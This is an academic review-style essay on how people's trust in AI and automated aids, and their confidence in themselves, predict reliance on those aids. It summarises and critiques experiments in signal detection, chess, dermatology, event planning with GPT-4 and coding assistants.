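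Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared explanations of this kind. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time. The aid raised their sensitivity by 0.54 on average. Their sensitivity was still 0.29 below what they would have achieved by leaving every decision to the better performer, either themselves or the aid, and 0.69 below what the best possible use of a two-answer cue would have achieved. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, which should have made much better results possible but made no detectable difference.

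Two descriptions fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data about equally well. People may shift their cut-offs too little, or they may settle disagreements with the aid at random, each deferring at their own rate. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first description, partly because the second implied that people had no common tendency to use the aid too much or too little. Hua and colleagues' face-matching results also count against purely random deference, since people switched to the system's answer much more often after a guess than after an answer they were sure of.

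Disuse also seems to increase as aids improve. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. People used the least reliable aid almost ideally, but their use became less efficient as reliability rose. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people fell furthest below ideal performance when the aid was most reliable or the task was hardest. Under the comparison hypothesis, a better aid should increase trust and a harder task should reduce self-confidence, so both should increase use. People may well increase their use in both cases, but by too little.

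### What the ratings predicted

Students' average confidence in their own decisions was 3.48. Wiczorek and Meyer compared this with trust after practice, which averaged 3.35 for the better aid and 2.53 for the worse one. Students rated themselves about as highly as the better aid, which made roughly half as many errors as they did. This could be overconfidence, too little trust, or a difference in how people use the two scales.

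Trust in the better aid was so close to self-confidence that the switching rule predicts some students will follow the aid and others will not, so partial use on average is consistent with the rule. The worse aid is a harder test because average relative trust was −0.95. If the two ratings were normally distributed and unrelated, about one student in six trusted the worse aid more than themselves. If those students had copied it and the rest had ignored it, average sensitivity would have been about 1.67, close to the actual 1.6. But the copiers' cut-offs would then have shifted very far and everyone else's not at all, so the shifts would have varied much more than they did (their standard deviations were only 0.3 to 0.5). Most students probably gave some weight to an aid that they trusted less than themselves, contrary to the rule.

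Wiczorek and Meyer also tested whether the hypothesis held as a general tendency. Trust after practice correlated at 0.31 with reliance in the main block and at 0.32 with sensitivity, but not significantly with compliance. Self-confidence did not correlate significantly with any of the three measures. They took this as evidence that trust, but not self-confidence, predicts behaviour.

However, these correlations combine students with different aids. Those with the better aid trusted it more and relied on it more, with an average reliance of 0.9 compared with 0.35 for the worse aid. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, these differences alone would create a correlation of about 0.25 between trust and reliance, even if trust made no difference among students with the same aid. The corresponding figure for sensitivity is 0.31, almost exactly what Wiczorek and Meyer found.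 For compliance it is 0.19, too small to be significant with 80 people. Their correlations may therefore arise mainly because people trust and follow better aids more.

This difference could not have made self-confidence a better predictor of reliance, because students rated their self-confidence before they had used either aid. The lack of correlation between self-confidence and reliance is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the face-matching study, self-confidence correlated at −0.17 with improvement, and an experiment with 80 people has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

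Wiczorek and Meyer did not calculate each student's relative trust. If self-confidence was unrelated to both trust and reliance, subtracting it from trust would have lowered the correlation with reliance from 0.31 for trust alone to about 0.22.

The effects of feedback are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Feedback increased both compliance and reliance, but trust after the main block was no higher with feedback than without it. (The article's abstract states that feedback increased trust, but the reported results show no significant effect.) Confidence went up, from 3.2 to 4.0 among students with the better aid. Taken at face value, these results mean that students who received feedback had lower trust relative to their self-confidence but used the aid more. However, the second confidence question concerned decisions made with the aid's help, so a high rating may partly reflect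 confidence in the aid.

### The aid as a teammate

Wiczorek and Meyer expected overconfidence to explain disuse, but it could not explain why students also followed an aid that was worse at the task than they were. They proposed that people who are given an assistant for a task feel that both they and the assistant should contribute. This would lead them to give a good aid too little influence, because they want to do their share, and a poor aid too much, because it is there to help.

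Wiczorek and Meyer based this idea partly on research into advice between people. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, trained people to different levels on a judgement task and then offered them advice. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attribute to a reluctance to reject help completely. According to Wiczorek and Meyer, the experts accepted about 20% of the novices' advice, and the novices never accepted more than 40% of anyone's advice.

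Human teams can also suffer when their members differ in ability. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, researchers made one member of each pair less accurate by adding noise to what that person saw. In one of two conditions, the pairs did worse than their better member would have done alone. *Making better decisions in groups* describes how small groups tend to give everyone's opinion equal weight, perhaps to avoid conflict or spread responsibility for difficult decisions.

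People are unlikely to be motivated by avoiding conflict when the aid is a coloured bar. Lewandowsky and colleagues' experiments also suggest caution about applying social explanations to machines, because presumed trustworthiness affected participants' delegation only to a partner they believed was human. A sense of responsibility for the task could still matter, since people can feel responsible for their job without having any feelings about the aid.

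Wiczorek and Meyer proposed the teammate explanation after seeing their results, and did not ask students whether they felt obliged to contribute or to use the aid. The explanation is also hard to test with average use alone, because both it and ideal combination predict some use of every aid. A better test would give participants different instructions about who is responsible for the decision while keeping the aid and the task the same. Wiczorek and Meyer similarly suggest that, in real workplaces, designers could assign the task to either the person or the aid, whichever is better at it, unless the two use different information. They also suggest showing users how certain the aid's advice is, although Bartlett and McCarley's participants gained nothing from such information.

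### Replies on behalf of the hypothesis

The students saw a cue on every product and could not avoid taking it in, so a defender of the hypothesis could argue that it applies only to discretionary automation, where Patton found some support for it. This argument would reconcile the hypothesis with the result but make the hypothesis much narrower. It also fits poorly with the face-matching study, in which the system's answers were always visible and Carragher and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.32 between relative trust and improvement.

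A better reason for doubt is that each rating scale had one question with five possible answers. The scales may have missed real differences between students, which would weaken any correlation between self-confidence and reliance. But poor scales cannot explain why students followed the worse aid at all, since their average trust in it was almost a full point below their self-confidence.

Students rated their confidence before using the aid, so their use of it could not have influenced the rating, whereas in the plant and warehouse experiments it could have. But they then practised with the aid for 80 trials, with feedback, and may have changed their opinion of their own ability before the main block began. Asking them to rate how well they could sort the products alone a second time, when they rated their trust in the aid, would have shown whether they had.

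## Overconfidence and underconfidence when taking advice from AI

Wiczorek and Meyer compared a single rating of self-confidence with 200 later decisions. Many experiments on advice from AI measure confidence closer to the decision. People answer a question, see the AI's answer, and give a final answer. The first answer lets researchers distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it.

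These experiments can also show how people who judge the AI correctly may still rely on it too much or too little because they misjudge their own ability. More accurate information about the AI would not help them.

### Chess with an unreliable AI

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, tested whether people's confidence in an AI or in themselves determines when they take its advice. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence*, describe the design in detail. One hundred people who knew the rules of chess worked on 30 puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and chose a final move. The AI suggested either the best move or the seventh best, which was always a bad one. For half of the participants, it gave good suggestions 80% of the time in the first 20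 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last ten. For the other half, these percentages were reversed.

After each puzzle, participants learned whether their final move was good. They then rated how good they were at making chess moves and how good the AI was, from "very bad" to "very good". They gave each pair of ratings before making their next choice, so the ratings could not simply reflect that choice.

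Self-confidence influenced whether people accepted the AI's suggestions, but confidence in the AI did not. This supports only half of the comparison hypothesis, which requires both to matter. It is also the reverse of Wiczorek and Meyer's result, in which trust predicted behaviour and self-confidence did not. The quality of the AI's suggestions changed greatly during the experiment, so trust is unlikely to have had no effect simply because the AI varied too little. But the result may be specific to chess. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes a related study in which both kinds of confidence affected whether designers accepted an AI's input, and did so in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicts.

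Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes. The feedback probably encouraged this, because it covered only the final move. A player who gave up a good move for a bad suggestion learned that the final move was bad, but not that the original one was good. If repeated failures like this lower trust from 4 to 3 and self-confidence from 4 to 2, relative trust rises from 0 to +1, and the player would be expected to follow the failing AI more. Chong and colleagues call this a vicious cycle. In Moray, Inagaki and Itoh's heating system, by contrast, less reliable automation lowered trust but not self-confidence.

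### People who overrate themselves

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied people who overestimate their own performance. The 249 online participants read short arguments and answered a four-option question about each. They then saw an AI's answer, which was right for four of every six questions, and could change their own. After the first six questions, they estimated how many they had got right, and 101 of them guessed too high.

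| | Underrated themselves | Judged accurately | Overrated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |

People who overrated themselves used the AI less and did worse, as one would expect if overconfidence leads to disuse. But part of this pattern comes from how He and colleagues formed the groups. Someone who estimated four correct answers had overrated themselves if they got three right and underrated themselves if they got five right. The AI was right more often than most participants, so people who ignored it tended to score lower, which made them more likely to end up in the overrating group. Disuse may therefore have caused some of the overestimates, as well as resulting from them. Participants were also estimating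 how many of their final answers were correct, and they gave those answers after seeing the AI's advice, so the estimates do not measure self-confidence alone.

He and colleagues tried to correct people's self-assessment with a tutorial. Half of the participants answered four more questions, learned the right answers and read why any wrong choice was wrong. The other half answered the same questions without feedback. Everyone then answered another six questions with the AI. Among the 87 people in the tutorial group who had misjudged their first score, the average error in estimating their score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

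| First estimate | People | Correct before tutorial | Correct after | Switched after disagreeing, before tutorial | Switched after disagreeing, after tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 37 | 73% | 55% | 47% | 48% |
| Too high | 50 | 46% | 51% | 31% | 36% |

The tutorial seems to have harmed people who had underrated themselves. It may have helped those who had overrated themselves, but their gain in accuracy was not significant. He and colleagues suggest that the first group may have come to think they were better than the AI, or lost confidence in it after seeing its mistakes. Neither explanation fits the switching figures, because this group switched to the AI's answer as often as before. Average trust in the AI also stayed at 3.0 out of 5. If trust stayed the same and self-assessment changed, reliance should have changed too under the comparison hypothesis, but neither group's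 switching changed significantly.

Chance may explain most of the change in accuracy. Luck alone gives scores on six questions a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, roughly how much participants' scores varied. People who had been lucky in the first set were more likely to have underrated themselves, and would tend to do worse in the next set even without a tutorial. After the tutorial, the two groups scored 55% and 51%, both near the overall average of 57%. To rule out chance, He and colleagues would have needed to compare these groups with people who had misjudged themselves in the same way but received no feedback. They found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance between all participants who took the tutorial and all who did not.

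### Learning when to be sure

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) object that He and colleagues' tutorial addressed how well people thought they did on the whole task, whereas people decide case by case whether to take advice. They therefore tried to make people's confidence in individual answers more accurate. Participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation. They judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and stated how sure they were, from 50% to 100%.

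Ma and colleagues measured calibration by grouping each participant's answers by stated confidence and comparing the confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

calibration error = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose someone gives ten answers at 60% confidence, of which six are right, and ten at 90%, of which seven are right. The gaps are 0 and 20 percentage points, so the calibration error is 10 points. The measure is noisy when people give few answers. If a perfectly calibrated person gave 20 answers, spread evenly over five confidence levels from 55% to 95%, luck alone would produce an average error of about 16 points.

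In the first of three studies by Ma and colleagues, 94 people judged 20 profiles with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. People with a larger calibration error more often ended up wrong when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). The study used the first error rate to measure disuse and the second to measure misuse. But people who are bad at the task will tend to make more errors of both kinds, and they will also have a larger calibration error unless they know how bad they are. The correlations may therefore reflect skill as much as reliance.

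The second study compared three remedies among 241 people who worked without AI. One group had to consider why their answer might be wrong before stating their confidence. Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third first practised on 20 profiles and learned after each whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident. They then saw a summary of their results.

People who considered the opposite, bet or got feedback were all more accurate than people who received no remedy. Considering the opposite and getting feedback also improved calibration, but betting did not. People who considered the opposite found the task more demanding and complex. People who received no remedy had the worst calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the two better-calibrated groups rated theirs, so the people who most need help may be unlikely to ask for it.

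In the third study, 57 people received the feedback and 60 did not, and all then took advice from an AI that displayed its own confidence. Those who had received feedback were less often wrong when the AI was right, but they were no better at resisting its advice when it was wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer given with more confidence, as the comparison hypothesis would predict for individual answers.

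Following the more confident party works only if confidence indicates who is right. In the first study, whose set-up Ma and colleagues kept, the AI was right on six of the ten profiles where its confidence was low and on nine of the ten where it was high. Its confidence was therefore well calibrated, but it was misleading on seven of the 20 profiles: the six the AI got right with low confidence and the one it got wrong with high confidence. People who had received feedback made more errors than the others on such profiles and fewer on the rest.

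The feedback seems to have improved people's own judgement more than their use of advice. Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's, were 78% correct, compared with 75% for the AI. They switched to the AI's answer about as often as people without feedback, and were not significantly more accurate when their first answer had differed from the AI's. Better first answers also reduce Ma and colleagues' measure of disuse, because it counts every wrong final answer when the AI was right. Seeing 20 correct answers gave people practice at the task, and the study cannot separate the effect of that practice from the effect of better-calibrated confidence.

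### Confidence in one answer and confidence in oneself

People have to summarise their whole record to rate their skill at a task. When they rate their confidence in a single answer, they can consider how hard that question seemed and whether they were guessing. The two ratings can easily differ, as when a good chess player is baffled by a particular position or a poor player recognises one from a book.

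Confidence in individual answers may predict reliance when general self-confidence does not, because people with the same general self-confidence can differ in how sure they are on the questions where they disagree with the AI. Suppose two people both rate their general ability at 75%, and both switch to the AI's answer whenever they are less than 70% sure of their own. Each disagrees with the AI on four questions. The first is 55%, 60%, 85% and 95% sure of her answers to them, so she switches on two. The second is 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% sure of his, so he switches on all four.

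A person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often they are right when they disagree with an AI. If someone is right on 64% of questions with two possible answers, the AI is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, the person will be right in only 31% of disagreements. When the two agree, the person usually has no decision to make about the advice, but those questions still affect how accurate they think they are in general.

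Comparing one person's answers with each other also reduces the problem that people use rating scales differently. For this comparison, each person must give many answers and rate their confidence before seeing the advice.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied 27 people who each solved up to 16 visual puzzles that required finding the missing panel in a pattern. Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with theirs (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). For example, if a person with a confidence of 1 had an 80% chance of switching, that chance would fall to about 57% at a confidence of 3 and 31% at 5.

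The relationship is strong, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group. The analysis also mixes differences between people with differences among each person's answers, so the relationship may exist partly because confident people ignore AI in general.

Participants in this study probably relied on the AI too little. Their first answers were right 37% of the time, and this rose to only 50% after they saw the AI's answers, even though they had learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their average confidence before seeing its answers was 3.7 out of 5, which seems high for people who were usually wrong, although the scale does not translate into percentages.

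Two other experiments suggest that confidence in individual answers matters. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner’s identity can tell about change*, people judged the direction of moving dots, then saw the answer of a human or machine partner. Their confidence was a better predictor of whether they changed their minds than the difficulty of the question or the accuracy of their judgement. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people were surer of their final answer when they rejected wrong advice than when they made an error, so their confidence was some help in recognising bad advice. But people who switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one felt no surer than people who made an error.

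Hua and colleagues found the same dependence in face matching, a task in which general self-confidence had been almost unrelated to ability. The chess study also measured general self-confidence, but players rated it again after every puzzle, just after the feedback. They may have adjusted their ratings to their latest results, which could help explain why the ratings predicted their next choice.

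### Confident dermatologists

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a study in which 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years of experience, judged 24 images of skin lesions. They rated each lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI's judgement and could change their rating. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate.

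Participants were about 64% accurate on their own, and the AI's advice raised their accuracy by only one percentage point. Accepting all of its advice would have raised it to 79%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of cases.

More experienced dermatologists were more confident, and they trusted and followed the AI less. But they were not significantly more accurate, so their extra confidence led to disuse without reflecting greater skill at this task. Across all dermatologists in the study, however, the more confident ones tended to be more accurate. They were also better at keeping their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and not significantly worse at accepting its corrections.

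Some of these results may come from how the study measured confidence. It treated an answer as confident if it was within 20 points of either end of the scale. A dermatologist who first placed a lesion at 90 had to move the answer much further to change the diagnosis than one who first placed it at 65. Answers between 41 and 60 counted as wrong whatever the lesion was, so hesitant dermatologists were bound to appear less accurate.

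The researchers also expected trust to matter less to dermatologists who were confident in their answers, but found no such effect. This is consistent with people simply subtracting self-confidence from trust, although Patton's third experiment had suggested that they do not. But the new test used only one set of figures for each dermatologist, so it could not show whether they depended more on trust for the images they were least sure about.

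Judging by the published test statistic, trust and confidence together explained only about 8% of the variance in how far dermatologists moved towards the AI's advice, slightly more than trust alone. The article gives higher percentages for some results, such as 24.1% for the effect of trust on accepting correct advice, but that figure matches the correlation of 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance.

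### Easy tasks and hard tasks

*Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* builds on people's tendency to think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones. This may be because people know less about others' performance than about their own, so their guesses about others are less extreme.

The same could happen with an AI. Suppose a person and an AI are both right 90% of the time on an easy task and 50% of the time on a hard one. The person might guess 85% for themselves and 80% for the AI on the easy task, and 55% and 60% on the hard one. Relative trust would then be −5 points on the easy task and +5 on the hard one, even though the person and the AI are equally accurate on both.

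This example also shows why people can appear both overconfident and underconfident on a hard task. The person overestimates their own accuracy by five points but the AI's by ten, so they hand over the task too readily. Correcting only their estimate of their own accuracy, by lowering it to 50%, would increase their relative trust to +10.

*Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* suggests aids that make a task seem less difficult, to prevent overreliance on automation. Such aids could help people who hand over hard tasks they would do just as well themselves, but could also make people too willing to work alone when the automation is better.

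### When people take on the AI's confidence

Remedies that improve self-confidence assume that the AI itself doesn't change it. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI's displayed confidence affects how confident people are in their own answers. They gave 270 people the same kind of income task that Ma and colleagues had used, with 40 profiles to judge alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. When working with the AI, participants answered and stated their confidence before seeing its answer. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%, while participants working alone were right 64% of the time.

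When people worked with the AI, the gap between their average confidence and 80.4% shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. When they worked alone again, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Some people became more confident and others less, so the AI did not simply raise everyone's confidence. The change did not differ significantly between people who could act on the AI's advice and those who only watched it make the decisions.

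People's confidence moved towards the AI's but their accuracy did not change, so calibration got worse for most of them. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, and moving towards it made them more overconfident. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so the shift helped them. The other 44 were underconfident, and a moderate shift towards the AI helped them too. Confidence and accuracy were weakly correlated at first (0.17), but the correlation fell to 0.03 after people had worked with the AI.

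An AI that displays high confidence could therefore make people rely on it less. Suppose someone who is right 64% of the time feels 72% sure, while the AI is 80% sure. The gap between them is 8 points, but it would be 16 if the person's confidence matched their accuracy. If the person's confidence then rises to 76%, the gap shrinks to 4. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration more often failed to follow its correct advice and less often followed its wrong advice, as one would expect if they were more confident in themselves.

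All participants saw an AI with the same average confidence, which was fairly close to the middle of the scale (51% to 100%). Their own confidence ratings might have drifted towards the middle for some other reason, such as growing tired of using the ends of the scale. Giving different groups an AI with 60% or 95% confidence would test this. Telling people after each question whether they had been right weakened the shift. With this feedback, their confidence during the last 40 profiles was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

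Feedback may therefore protect people's self-confidence from the AI's influence, but only where someone knows the right answers. Confidence ratings also depend on when researchers ask for them. People's confidence in their final answers, given after advice, differed from the AI's confidence by 3.0 points on average, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students using ChatGPT were likewise 7.7 points more confident in their final decisions than students working alone. Like Wiczorek and Meyer's second confidence question, ratings given after advice partly measure confidence in the AI.

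## Confidence in oneself and in generative AI

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tested whether confidence in oneself and in the machine still predicts reliance when the advice comes from generative AI. People can copy the plans, essays and code it writes, keep a few lines or use them only for ideas, whereas a pump controller is either on or off and a chess player either accepts or rejects a suggested move.

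### Asking for a plan

In the first of two experiments, 200 people in the United States each planned four events: a team-building retreat, an office recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before each one, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in planning it and in a generative AI system's information for planning it. They then listed the steps, and could press a button to see the AI's advice. Everyone who pressed it saw the same advice for a given event, which GPT-4 had written in early 2024 from a fixed prompt. The most complete plan for each event earned $10.

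Participants asked for advice on 81% of the events. Each extra standard deviation of confidence in the AI added 1.64 to the log-odds of asking, and each extra standard deviation of self-confidence subtracted 1.68. For someone with a 50% chance of asking, one extra standard deviation of confidence in the AI would raise that chance to 84%, while one of self-confidence would lower it to 16%. If both ratings rose by one standard deviation, the chance would be about 49%.

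This is close to what subtracting self-confidence from trust would predict. The weights are almost equal and opposite, and the two ratings did not interact significantly, although they did in Patton's third experiment. People also gave the ratings before they chose. However, simple subtraction requires equal weights per point, and these weights are per standard deviation, which may cover more points on one scale than on the other.

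### How much of the advice people used

Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance as the cosine similarity between the advice and the submitted plan. To calculate it, researchers turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists:

similarity = Σ*a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*p*ᵢ²)

The *a*ᵢ are the numbers for the advice, and the *p*ᵢ are the numbers for the plan. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

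Among people who had asked for advice, similarity fell by 0.03 for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence and rose by 0.02 for each in confidence in the AI, again with no interaction. Both effects were significant and in the direction predicted by the comparison hypothesis, but they are small. Someone two standard deviations lower in self-confidence and two higher in confidence in the AI would submit a plan only 0.10 more similar to the advice. Judging by the test statistics, self-confidence explained roughly 6% of the remaining variance in similarity and confidence in the AI about 1%.

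These figures miss part of the ratings' influence, because people who were sure of themselves or doubted the AI often had not asked for advice at all. Of the plans written with advice, 53% had a similarity above 0.80, compared with 5% of those written without it. A rise of one standard deviation in self-confidence would lower a person's chance of asking from 81% to 44%. If the 53% and 5% stayed the same, the expected share of that person's plans above 0.80 would fall from 44% to 26%. Confidence in oneself and in the AI seems to affect whether people look at the advice much more than what they do with it afterwards.

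Similarity is also an ambiguous measure of reliance. Suppose the advice has nine steps, and a simple version of the measure records only which steps each text contains. A planner who keeps six steps and adds three of their own scores 0.67, and so does one who keeps four and adds nothing. A high score also doesn't prove copying, since some people who declined the advice wrote plans much like it. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, point out that someone who reuses AI text without editing it may still have judged it carefully first.

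### The missing step

Colombatto and colleagues had secretly removed one important step from each piece of advice, such as catering for the retreat. People who asked for advice tended to overlook the missing step. Only 15% of their plans included it, compared with 30% of the plans by people who did not ask. Neither kind of confidence predicted who would include it. The advice still made plans more complete overall. People who asked for it covered 55% of the steps in a model plan, while the others covered only 27%. GPT-4 did the scoring.

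In the second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 146 of 300 people to receive advice on the second and third of four events. The same trade-off appeared, so differences between people who do and don't seek advice cannot fully explain it. People given advice covered 56% of the model plan, compared with 44% for the rest, but included only 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25%. Their plans were also less similar to the advice than those of people who had asked for it, with 25% scoring above 0.80 in similarity.

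An omission like this is harder to notice than a wrong answer. Someone who disagrees with an AI about a face knows that one of them is mistaken, but someone reading a fluent plan that leaves out catering gets no such warning.

### Confidence after advice

In the first experiment, people who asked for advice while planning an event became more confident in the AI afterwards, and people who declined it became more confident in themselves. Each choice could therefore widen the gap in confidence that led to it. But people chose for themselves whether to get advice, so the advice may not have caused these changes.

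Random assignment in the second experiment removed this problem. Receiving advice raised confidence in the AI by about 0.24 standard deviations. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it raised self-confidence too, but average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice. Advice seems instead to have pulled self-confidence towards the middle. People whose earlier self-confidence rating was one standard deviation below average ended about 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than they would have without it, and people who had started one above ended about 0.11 lower.

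The effect did not last. Everyone planned the final event alone. Just before it, self-confidence had changed by the same amount in both groups since the first event, and the change in confidence in the AI did not differ significantly between them. Two pieces of advice may be too few to start a lasting cycle of growing trust and use.

### Critical thinking at work

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. For each task, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in their ability to do it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the output. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples, for instance by checking the accuracy of code.

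| One more point of confidence in | Change in the log-odds of critical thinking | Chance of critical thinking, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability | −0.69 | 43% |
| One's own ability without AI | +0.26 | 66% |
| One's own evaluation of the output | +0.31 | 67% |

Self-confidence and confidence in the AI had opposite effects on critical thinking, as the comparison hypothesis predicts if critical thinking is the opposite of reliance. But confidence in the AI had more than twice the weight of self-confidence, so the simple difference between the two ratings would describe these answers poorly. Respondents' general trust in generative AI had no detectable relation to critical thinking once the model included their ratings for the particular task.

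The survey is a weak test of the hypothesis. Every example came from a task on which the person had used AI, so the data omit people who preferred to work without it. Critical thinking is also a poor measure of reliance, because people can check a text thoroughly and then use all of it.

Respondents' answers also depend on memory and self-image. Lee and colleagues noticed that respondents sometimes confused less effort with less critical thinking. People who see themselves as competent may also like to see themselves as careful, which would link self-confidence to reported critical thinking even if they checked the AI's output no more than others did. Lee and colleagues do not claim that confidence caused the differences in reported critical thinking.

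Colombatto and colleagues counted how many of the missing steps people included, a measure that does not depend on self-report. In their second experiment, self-confident people included more of these steps. They were probably better planners rather than more careful readers of the AI's text, since the relationship was about as strong without advice as with it.

### Delegating to a chatbot or coding assistant

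*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes an experiment that measured people's confidence in themselves and in an AI before every choice. For each of 30 items, 240 participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. After each item, participants saw the correct answer, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves.

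An increase from 0 to 100 in belief in the AI raised the log-odds of delegating by 1.92, and the same increase in self-confidence lowered them by 1.54. These estimates are statistically compatible with effects of equal size in opposite directions. The paper's introduction reports no effect of self-confidence once belief in the AI is taken into account, but the results tables show a clear one. In a model without belief in the AI, the effect of self-confidence was smaller (−1.12). This would happen if people who rated themselves highly also tended to rate the AI highly, as they did in the face-matching study.

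The combined effect is gradual. Suppose someone rates the AI at 40 and themselves at 80, then reverses the ratings. If they delegate half the time when the ratings are equal, their chance of delegating rises from about 33% to 67%. The switching rule predicts a rise from 0% to 100%.

Self-confidence before a task did not significantly predict the first choice, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the later effect. The AI's answers were scripted and either right or wrong, and participants received immediate feedback, so the experiment resembles earlier tests of AI advice more than it resembles writing an essay with a chatbot.

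The study did resemble chatbot use in one way, because participants used the same system for unrelated tasks. Those who ended one task with 10 points more belief in the AI than others started the next with about 3 points more. But this link almost vanished when the analysis compared each person only with themselves. Some people may expect more of AI on every task, rather than carry an impression from one task to the next.

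Evidence from real coding assistants is less precise. *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants* (2026) studied GitHub Copilot and found that nearly all participants with lower self-efficacy dropped their own ideas for Copilot's, gave it work they thought was too hard for them, or trusted it out of self-doubt. Some had meant to solve the problem on their own. Participants with higher self-efficacy set the same suggestions aside. If self-doubt creates trust, then trust and self-confidence are not separate quantities that a person weighs against each other.

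People may also use output they do not trust. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants often used a chatbot's answers to complete a task while doubting that the answers were accurate. The answers were easy to get but hard to inspect. When asked which tool they felt more confident in, participants leaned towards a dashboard. Most of them were computer science students, who may know more than other users about chatbots' faults.

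### Whose performance was it?

People who use generative AI can misjudge how well they have done. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each. Participants scored about 3 points higher than an earlier group without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 452 people, which had its own group without AI and paid participants for accurate estimates.

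These participants overestimated how well they had done with help, which does not necessarily mean that they overestimated their own ability. The effect on later reliance depends on how they divide the credit between themselves and ChatGPT. Suppose a participant would score 10 alone, scores 13 with ChatGPT, and believes she scored 17. If she credits ChatGPT with 3 of those points, she will think she could have scored 14 alone, and may later turn down help she needs. If she credits it with 7, she will judge her own ability correctly but expect too much of ChatGPT.

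People can also misjudge how much they learn when using AI. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found that people who used a standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least of any group. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it, and did not notice the decline. These students would presumably have overrated their unaided skill if asked to compare it with the model's.

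But working with AI can also lower people's self-confidence. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people who wrote with a language model came to trust it more and lost confidence in their own ability. Both changes raise trust relative to self-confidence, so under the comparison hypothesis these writers should delegate more to the model as they continue. Inflated scores and falling self-efficacy can coexist, because a writer can be pleased with a text and still doubt that they could have written it alone.

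### What counts as working without AI

A programmer who has always used an AI assistant may have no recent unaided work by which to judge their own ability, whereas an operator in the pasteurization plant could switch a pump to manual and see what happened. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), junior software developers described finishing tasks with AI in programming languages they had not yet mastered. For some of these tasks, they had no manual alternative to compare with the AI.

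The wording of a question can make this difficulty easy to miss. Lee and colleagues asked about doing a task "without GenAI", whereas Colombatto and colleagues asked, "How confident are you in planning this event?" Someone who expected to use the AI's advice could give a high rating on the second question because of that advice.

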